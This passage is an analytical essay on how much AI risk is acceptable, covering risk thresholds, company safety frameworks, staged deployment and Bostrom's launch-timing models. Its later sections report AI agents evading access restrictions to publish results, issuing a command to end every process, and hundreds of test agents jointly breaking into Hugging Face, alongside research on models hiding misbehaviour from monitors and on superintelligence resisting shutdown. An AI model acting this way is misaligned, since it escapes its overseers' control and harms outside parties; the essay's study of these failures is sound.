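Two very different situations fit that number. In the first, AI causes scattered accidents that kill about 8,000 people every year. In the second, AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, and otherwise kills no one. Over a century, the accidents would kill about 800,000 people. In the second situation, AI would most likely kill no one over that time, but there would be about a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction.

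A limit on each individual's risk treats these situations as equal because everyone's chance of dying is the same in both, but the curves do not. Extended to 8 billion deaths, even the milder curve from the invented example permits a yearly probability of only one in 8 trillion. The steeper one permits about one in 6.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is too small for any evidence to establish.

Neither figure should be taken directly from the curve as a limit for AI. Authorities draw such curves for hazards like a single dam, and a technology that benefits the whole world might reasonably be allowed more risk than a dam that serves one valley. But the gap between one in a million and one in 8 trillion shows that adopting the standards of other industries settles little, because someone still has to decide whether the limit protects each person or the population as a whole.

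There are good reasons to be stricter about extinction than about scattered deaths, even before counting the people who would never be born. One is that officials can check whether a limit on scattered deaths is being met. If they expected 8,000 a year and counted 20,000, they would know the estimate was wrong and could tighten the rules. They couldn't check an estimate of extinction risk this way, because there would be no earlier extinctions to count. Even if the true risk were 1 per cent a year, 10,000 times the limit, humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, and nothing in the record would show that the limit had been exceeded.

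### Trinity and the Compton constant

The best-known precedent for a numerical limit on the risk of killing everyone comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. In 1942 its physicists considered whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. They calculated that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The project tested the bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test.

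That calculation gives a margin of safety rather than a probability. The famous probability is associated with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton decided that the work should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Nautilus adds that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met this limit, and that nobody could be sure the figures were right.

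Other accounts differ. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives slightly less than one in three million, and presents it as the result of the calculation, not as a limit Compton set beforehand. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, about ninety times as high, and call the story apocryphal.

If Buck's version is right, the limit was not especially strict. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The scientists also accepted the risk in secret on behalf of everyone else, and Buck's readers learned of the limit fourteen years after the test. Trinity is therefore a poor model of how to choose a limit, but it does show that people in charge of a dangerous project can ask how likely it is to end the world and make their decision depend on the answer.

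Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wants AI companies to follow the precedent. In 2025 he proposed that any company building superintelligence calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a method, the results would create political pressure for all of them to comply.

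The Compton constant would vary with the system, the safeguards and the company, and it is far harder to calculate than the heat balance of a fireball. PC Gamer reported Tegmark's own result as a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, but the underlying experiments tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including one in which a model role-played an attempt to escape from a company. Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger model, would succeed against a much stronger opponent. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in the best game and 9.4 per cent in the escape game. They caution that role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping. The failure rate of about 90 per cent in the escape game suggests that this form of supervision is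 weak, but it does not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

AI companies have mostly avoided numbers like Compton's and set capability thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these, which name abilities that would make an AI too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI, for example, reserved its highest level of cyber risk for models that could do things like find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*).

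Developers can test a model's capabilities much more easily than they can estimate the risk it poses. But the same capability may be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another, depending on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A company that sets only capability thresholds may therefore stay within all of them without knowing how much risk it is accepting.

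Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the risk threshold first and deriving the capability threshold from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator will tolerate an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful attack with a biological weapon. Analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one. They estimate that a model able to solve practical laboratory problems would raise each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, for a total increase of about two points, or twenty times the limit. Safeguards that denied the model's help to 95 per cent of the groups would bring the increase down to 0.1 points. The capability threshold is then the ability to solve laboratory problems, and any model that reaches it needs safeguards at least that effective.

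The example also shows why a safety margin is necessary. If twenty groups made the attempt instead of ten, safeguards that worked 95 per cent of the time would leave twice the permitted risk. They would have to work 97.5 per cent of the time to stay within the limit.

An even simpler measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues regard training computation as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely, since it is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

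### What companies promise and what the law requires

In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores. The grades measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and the graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy that came third.

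None of the twelve policies stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but did not set a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind said it had not set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. The policies were more specific about misuse than about the irreversible failures for which a limit would matter most.

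No company committed itself to a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as keeping the success rate of "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) below 1 per cent.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, also found that companies often leave out safety margins, tend to judge each type of risk separately, and seldom explain how to judge the total. Five independent risks that each fall just within a one-in-a-million limit add up to almost five in a million. Risks can be added this way when each is a probability of death, but there is no obvious way to add a risk of mass casualties to a loss of privacy.

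Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the extra danger a new model adds to a baseline, which may be their previous model or a competitor's. This comparison makes some sense, since a model that can recite a dangerous recipe changes little if the recipe is already freely available. But the baseline moves with every release. If each new model were 10 per cent riskier than the last, every increase would look small, yet after twenty releases the risk would be nearly seven times as high. A fixed limit on total risk would eventually stop this growth, even if each increase were small enough to pass a marginal-risk test.

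The EU AI Act's rule on residual risk, Article 9(5), will apply both to each hazard and to a high-risk system as a whole. It therefore addresses overall risk, which companies neglect, but it does not set the missing numerical limits.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the Act by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires them to define when a risk is acceptable and to include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that miss some of those abilities, and safeguards that users bypass. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the Code lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate". Two developers could use that word for risks that differ a thousandfold.

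California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also relies on published safety policies. Neither state sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Fining companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to make vague ones, because a violation is harder to prove when a company has promised to avoid "unreasonable" risk than when it has promised to keep the risk below one in a million.

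In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are also the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI, but encourage companies to start experimenting with their own.

### Acceptable misalignment

*Acceptable Misalignment*, by van Lier and colleagues (October 2026), calls for more than a numerical limit on risk. It concerns robots that keep learning after their release. Designers cannot foresee everything such a robot will learn, so van Lier and colleagues expect some misalignment to remain however hard designers work to remove it. They compare the robot to a playground, whose builders cannot prevent every fall but can make sure that no child falls far or lands on concrete.

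They set three conditions for accepting the residual risk. First, it must be limited, which depends on its probability and severity, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms might accumulate. Second, it must be justified to the public, including the people who bear it, and those people need some means of protection or redress. Third, the assessment must remain open to revision. For example, playground equipment that was safe when built now sometimes burns children because summers have become hotter.

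Developers would first test what the robot can do and make its appearance match its abilities, for instance by removing eyes that cannot see. Experts would then decide where it may be used. It would first learn on the job, under supervision, in an organisation such as a hospital or museum. Only later would it enter private homes, where it could learn only behaviour approved during the earlier stage. At each stage the developers could stop or go back.

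The conditions expose weaknesses in a purely numerical limit. A one-in-a-million average can hide a much higher risk to a small group, and a limit that was sensible when regulators chose it may become too loose as robots become more common.

The claim that a low probability never makes a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable is harder to defend. An airliner crash is irreversible and catastrophic for everyone aboard, yet regulators and passengers accept a small enough chance of one. Van Lier and colleagues could reply that they mean harm on a much larger scale. They would then have to say where that scale begins, and why a one-in-a-billion chance is acceptable just below that threshold but no chance is acceptable just above it.

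Van Lier and colleagues' requirement that the assessment stay open to revision gives a better reason for caution about superintelligence. A regulator can ground an aircraft, and a hospital can switch off a robot. If people could not stop a superintelligence after releasing it, revising the assessment would change nothing, so the requirement would not be met, whatever the estimated probability. Van Lier and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they leave systems based on language models to future work.

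### If nobody can measure the risk

The most serious objection to an explicit limit is that nobody can tell whether an AI meets it. Aviation regulators have decades of flight records, and engineers can test a part until it breaks, but there is no comparable evidence about loss of control over a superintelligence. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and that a limit may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. Zamalloa-Chion, who wants very strict limits, worries about "clever arguments from AI labs" that the chance of doom is one in 10 billion.

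For some risks the objection is overstated. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, because otherwise nobody will know when a system is approaching them. They propose Bayesian networks, which break a risk into connected events, assign each a probability that depends on the others, and update the estimates as evidence arrives. They apply the method to phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of ordinary phishing messages get past filters and 2 per cent of the people who receive those respond, so 0.2 per cent of messages succeed. If AI raised those figures to 20 and 5 per cent, 1 per cent of messages would succeed, five times as many. Investigators can measure each step, and if better filters stopped more messages, they could change one number and recalculate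 the success rate.

This works because phishing happens constantly and leaves records. For loss of control, most of the numbers in such a network would be expert guesses, and the calculation would make them look more exact than they are.

Even so, a regulator can apply a limit without measuring the risk precisely, because it needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the limit. A limit of one in a million per year allows a total risk of about one in 10,000 over a century. The critic's estimate of 2.6 per cent is much lower than Yudkowsky's, but it is still 260 times that total. Under this limit, an expert who put the risk at 1 per cent and one who put it at 50 per cent would both have to reject deployment.

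Those who think the risk is far below one in a million would not be persuaded by these estimates, so it matters who has the burden of proof. If the regulator had to show that a system was too dangerous, a limit on an unmeasurable risk would indeed be unenforceable, because the regulator could never show that the risk exceeded it. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft is safe enough. Under the same rule, a developer could not deploy a system without a credible estimate of its risk that makes some allowance for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

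That rule would currently amount to a ban on superintelligence, whatever number the regulator chose. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would instead let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, so a developer or regulator could still proceed when the estimate is bad or missing. That flexibility is reasonable for a chatbot that its maker can withdraw, but it would remove most of the limit's intended protection if nobody could withdraw the system.

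## The case for deploying in stages and correcting errors

Much of the evidence for a credible estimate of a system's risk comes from deploying it, so a rule that demands such an estimate before any deployment is hard to meet. Supporters of staged deployment therefore want developers to release a system to a few people, watch what goes wrong, fix it, and only then widen access. They expect errors and try to keep each one small enough to correct.

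### Why developers learn from use

Tests miss failures that look obvious afterwards. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its developer checked it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old records include that information, but hospitals need the prediction before a doctor has prescribed the drugs. Similarly, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

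Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Anyone who introduces such a technology is in effect running a social experiment. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what to change, and by the time its harms are clear, society may depend on it too heavily to change it.

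Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually and improve it while it is still used on a small scale, whereas the usual response is to try harder to predict the harms. He doubts that prediction can remove all surprises, and worries that it draws attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume the planet. His approach follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured limited social experiments over revolutionary change.

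Van de Poel sets sixteen conditions for such an experiment. Developers must first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They must then monitor the effects, be able and willing to stop, contain harm as far as reasonably possible, expand deliberately, and avoid locking society into one design. Harm should be reversible, or the people harmed should be compensated. Several others concern consent and fairness. A company that released a product to everyone and waited for complaints would fail most of the conditions.

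OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, OpenAI says it now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and that developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. If AI instead leapt from toy problems to transforming the world, developers would learn little from earlier systems about the one that mattered, so they should treat every system with more caution than its apparent power warrants. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse.

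OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model produced.

The statement does not specify how much evidence of danger would be enough to hold a model back. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that it subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Staged deployment does not settle where the burden of proof should lie, because a developer can either require evidence of safety before each expansion or keep expanding until there is evidence of danger.

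### Driverless cars

The strongest example for early release comes from road safety. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether regulators should allow driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers or wait until they are nearly perfect. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people would buy the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

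| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | By release in 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing self-driving cars early saves about 520,000 more lives than releasing them later, even though the first cars are hardly better than human drivers. Early release saves more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saves more in the near term.

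Reaching the point where driverless cars are both safe and common sooner matters far more than the quality of the first models, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die in crashes if humans did all the driving. If driverless cars account for 1 per cent of miles and are 10 per cent safer, they save 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 40 lives a year. If they account for 80 per cent of miles and are 90 per cent safer, they save 28,800. Almost all the benefit therefore comes in the later years.

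Releasing self-driving cars early brings their safety benefits forward in two ways. Cars on the road gather experience that helps engineers improve them, and buyers have more time to replace their old vehicles. In RAND's example, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only about five years sooner, so faster learning explains only part of the gain. A good deal of it comes from people switching sooner.

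RAND explains that its model works out what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve, so the figure of 1.1 million is not a forecast. The advantage would shrink if wider use did not make the cars safer, or if early crashes put buyers off. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". When the study came out, her husband was running a company that developed self-driving vehicles. RAND said that this did not influence the study and that the report was peer reviewed.

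The real driverless car industry expanded much more slowly than in the early-release scenario. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through its cycle of practice and improvement in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the equivalent cycle for driverless cars has taken over two decades, because safety limited how far each round of driving could expand on the last.

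They also argue that careful companies did better commercially. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results of the four companies they compared. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Four companies are too few to show that safety caused success, but the comparison does show that correction was possible because crashes were visible, people could usually tell whose car was at fault, and officials could take away a company's licence.

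### Locks and alarms

Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) applies similar reasoning to much more capable AI. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. He quotes a former colleague who said that alarms, rather than locks, protect houses from burglary.

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get a harmful answer, but also more likely to be detected. Suppose an AI refuses 99 per cent of a would-be attacker's requests and a monitor notices only 1 per cent of them, with each request an independent attempt. After 500 requests, the attacker has a 99.3 per cent chance of having received at least one harmful answer, and the monitor has the same chance of having noticed at least one request.

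An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond in time and is strong enough to stop the intruder. A burglar has to leave before the police arrive because they can overpower him. But an attacker who gets the crucial answer on the third attempt may already have what he needs when monitoring detects him on the three-hundredth. If the intruder is a superintelligence, there may be nobody strong enough to stop it.

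Barak does not think that use will make AI safe without deliberate work. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took fifty years to cut passenger deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold, or by about 9 per cent a year. Achieving the same reduction in five years would require cutting risk by about 60 per cent a year. Barak says that AI developers do not have fifty years, because AI may go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship in a decade. He wants them to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety throughout.

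### When trial and error works

People can learn from driverless cars' mistakes because they notice the crashes, each crash harms only a few people, investigators can find the cause, engineers can fix it, and next year's car closely resembles this year's. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with a superintelligence.

Organisations can correct an AI's errors only if they notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to notice dangerous AI early because they give a system important work only after it has done lesser work well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before they put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but it is less convincing for one that understands what its owners want and behaves well until it has enough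 power to disobey them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by inspecting the system's internal workings and using other AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that this will be difficult. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew they were being watched, and findings that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to conceal its misbehaviour. Correction can then make the problem harder to see. Suppose monitors can detect 90 of a model's 100 harmful tendencies. If its developers remove those 90, the monitoring record will look the same as if the model had none left, though 10 remain.

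Failures must also stay small enough to survive. One crash kills a handful of people, but a fault in software that controls most of a country's cars could cause thousands of crashes at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless AI companies to go out of business, but admit that a company whose AI controlled nearly every consumer device might "take down civilization with it". They see this as a reason to prevent such a concentration of power.

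Barak gives a different reason to think that the damage from even a superintelligence's failure could be limited. The damage an agent can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. North Korea has more than fifty nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world if it had existed in its present form 200 years ago, but today other countries contain it. Barak says "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity. But if there were many, the aligned ones could defend people against a rogue, provided they had far more computing power than the others.

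Barak's defence depends on the systems not all going wrong together. Imagine ten equally powerful superintelligences, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If their failures are independent, the chance that six or more are misaligned is about one in 6,800. If they all inherit the same flaw from the same training methods, the chance rises to 10 per cent. The defence therefore requires variety, as a layered safety plan does, and AI companies that copy one another's methods may not provide it.

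Society can also limit the damage by becoming more resilient. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that computer worms once spread through the internet almost unopposed, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Software companies learned to find and patch weaknesses faster, partly by paying outsiders to report them, and governments did not ban computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want hospitals, schools and power grids to get the same kind of help against AI-assisted attacks, but concede that the American government has so far done little to provide it. In their earlier essay, they also concede that some measures for making society resilient to ordinary AI, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

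People usually have to trace a failure to its cause before they can fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, investigators can often identify the fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Critics blame social media's recommendation systems for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much of the harm these systems cause, and regulators have been slow to act. An AI that advised millions of people might also cause diffuse harm that is hard to trace. Großmann adds that AI systems that each behave well can cause harm together, through competition or feedback between them, leaving no single faulty model to fix.

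A partial remedy is to build in a halt that works whatever the cause of the problem. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. Afterwards, regulators tightened the use of "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too sharply, and they did not need a complete theory of the crash to do so. But circuit breakers work because the trading programs cannot override them.

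Repair also requires that someone can still withdraw or change the system. Even an obedient AI could become hard to switch off if banks, hospitals and power companies could no longer function without it, as in Collingridge's dilemma. A superintelligence might also resist being switched off or changed. If it did, a catastrophic failure would make it impossible to meet van de Poel's requirement that harm be reversible, or at least that its victims be compensated.

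The last condition is that the next system must resemble the previous one enough for the lessons to carry over. Supporters of staged deployment have a real argument that it will. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, with no single moment at which AI becomes superintelligent. If he is right, researchers can develop safety methods on today's models and discard those that show no sign of working. His view contradicts the first-attempt argument's assumption that the important differences will all appear at once.

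Even when change is gradual, some lessons may not carry over. Van de Poel observes that people have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years but have very little experience relevant to storing nuclear waste for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, experience with AI systems that people can stop may be a poor guide to systems they cannot stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk from an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0 or 100 per cent, and further observation resolved the question. They hope research will likewise show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger. But astronomers can watch an asteroid without affecting its path, whereas giving a superintelligence real power as a test could itself cause the catastrophe.

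### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staged deployment worked much as its supporters intend, exposing serious failures that the company had to correct. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had used it to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website.

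OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole task rather than one action at a time. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious evasion of its safeguards.

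This is good evidence that a developer can learn from failures that its tests missed. OpenAI noticed the failures, limited their effects, found some of the causes and made changes. The evidence that the changes worked is weaker. OpenAI was assessing its own product, the replay covered only a small set of situations, and OpenAI gave no figure for how many failures the safeguards caught. It judged all the failures they missed to be of low severity, but in one, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so a severity scale based on actual harm can underrate near misses like this one.

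OpenAI could not undo the publication, either. It took the results down quickly, but other people had already seen them. The results described a better way to train a small language model for a public contest, and six later record-breaking entries cited them, including one by another company's AI. The leak was harmless, perhaps even useful, but instructions for building a weapon could have spread the same way.

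The episode also shows how an unverified assumption can survive for years. OpenAI believed its restrictions were adequate because earlier models gave up when they met one. The new model kept trying and found a weakness within about an hour. Those who argue for near-flawless safety predict this kind of mistake, although here the consequences were small and the developer could correct it.

A more serious failure came in July, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. Großmann quotes METR's finding that agents recognised that the attack was unintended and took part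 anyway. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the task's intended scope, but added that the task was impossible and noted "peers doing it".

The timing of the incident suggests that developers may not notice failures promptly. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, the same day it published its account of correcting the long-running model.

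The number of agents involved also matters for Barak's argument that well-behaved systems could restrain a rogue. More than half of the agents went wrong together, and some continued partly because others were doing the same. Their failures were therefore far from independent, although about 500 agents did not join in.

Agents from other developers also accessed outside systems during tests in 2026. Developers responded by pausing work, adding safeguards and resuming, and in one case by shelving a planned release. Supporters of staged deployment can fairly point out that companies changed their plans in response to real failures, even though this set them back somewhat, and that nobody had to prove a theorem about alignment first. However, competition may make such pauses difficult to sustain.

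Those who want stronger guarantees can point out that these failures occurred during testing, when mistakes are not supposed to reach the public. The developers wrongly assumed that their test environments were sealed, and outsiders bore some of the consequences. Starting with a small, contained stage does not limit harm if the containment fails.

Every correction in 2026 depended on the developers still being able to pause the systems after discovering what had happened. OpenAI expects that failures that tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks. A developer who relies on correction therefore has to show, before each expansion, that people could notice and stop the worst failure the system might plausibly cause at that stage. Experience can supply much of the evidence for a chatbot or a small fleet of driverless cars, but the developer would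 need the evidence before deploying a system that might be able to prevent its own withdrawal.

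## The case that delay has a price in lives

Developers need time to gather evidence that they could stop a dangerous system, and people die in the meantime. RAND's study of driverless cars estimated how many people would die because of a late release. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a similar calculation for superintelligence, which might save almost everyone alive or kill them all. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, nevertheless concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and pause briefly before deploying it.

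He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. His models therefore count the deaths of people alive at the time of extinction, but not the loss of future generations. This choice matters because, as Binder observed in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole.

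### Roulette or surgery

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. A player who puts the gun down can expect to go on living, so pulling the trigger only adds danger. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a different position, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will die within decades unless something changes. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

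He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthier years. The patient might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but not indefinitely.

Bostrom is right that refusing to launch a superintelligence does not make anyone safe from death. But he compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient with months to live, while he estimates that the average person has another forty years, so humanity has much more time to look for a safer approach. The patient also consents to the operation and risks only one life, whereas a launch would risk the lives of people who never agreed to it.

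### The break-even risk

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

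If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without superintelligence as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

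x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

With only 20 added years, but a life twice as good, the limit rises from 33 to 67 per cent.

Some readers took 97 per cent to be the risk that Bostrom considers acceptable. He replied that it marks only the point where life expectancy breaks even under the model's assumptions, and that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading. He had invited the misunderstanding by heading the tables of these limits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "Acceptable AI-risk".

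A variation on the model shows why breaking even is not enough. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that the launch kills. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 56 years, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable.

The model also leaves out futures worse than death, because both quality weights must be positive. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a future as bad as a successful one would be good, the break-even risk of extinction would fall from 97 to 77 per cent.

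### How long to wait

The second model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at p<sub>0</sub> and falls at a proportional rate k, so that after t years it is P = p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−kt</sup>. Life expectancy is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch, plus the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years they can expect afterwards:

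E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>(1 − P)/m<sub>1</sub>.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + k).

Bostrom's Appendix A expresses the same result as a launch date: t = (1/k) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + k)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]. If the starting risk is below the threshold, the best time to launch is immediately.

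The formula is easier to understand when rearranged as kP = m<sub>0</sub>(1 − P) − m<sub>1</sub>. The left side is roughly how much the risk of catastrophe falls during another year of waiting. The term m<sub>0</sub>(1 − P) is the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The small term m<sub>1</sub> is subtracted to account for the year of ordinary life people enjoy while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

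If m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, k = 0.1 and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 per cent. The risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. The table compares launching then with launching at other dates.

| Launch after | Risk of catastrophe at launch | People alive today who survive until launch | Life expectancy from today |
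|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 79% | 899 years |
| 20 years | 7% | 61% | 807 years |
| 30 years | 2.5% | 47% | 666 years |
| Never | None | Not applicable | 40 years |

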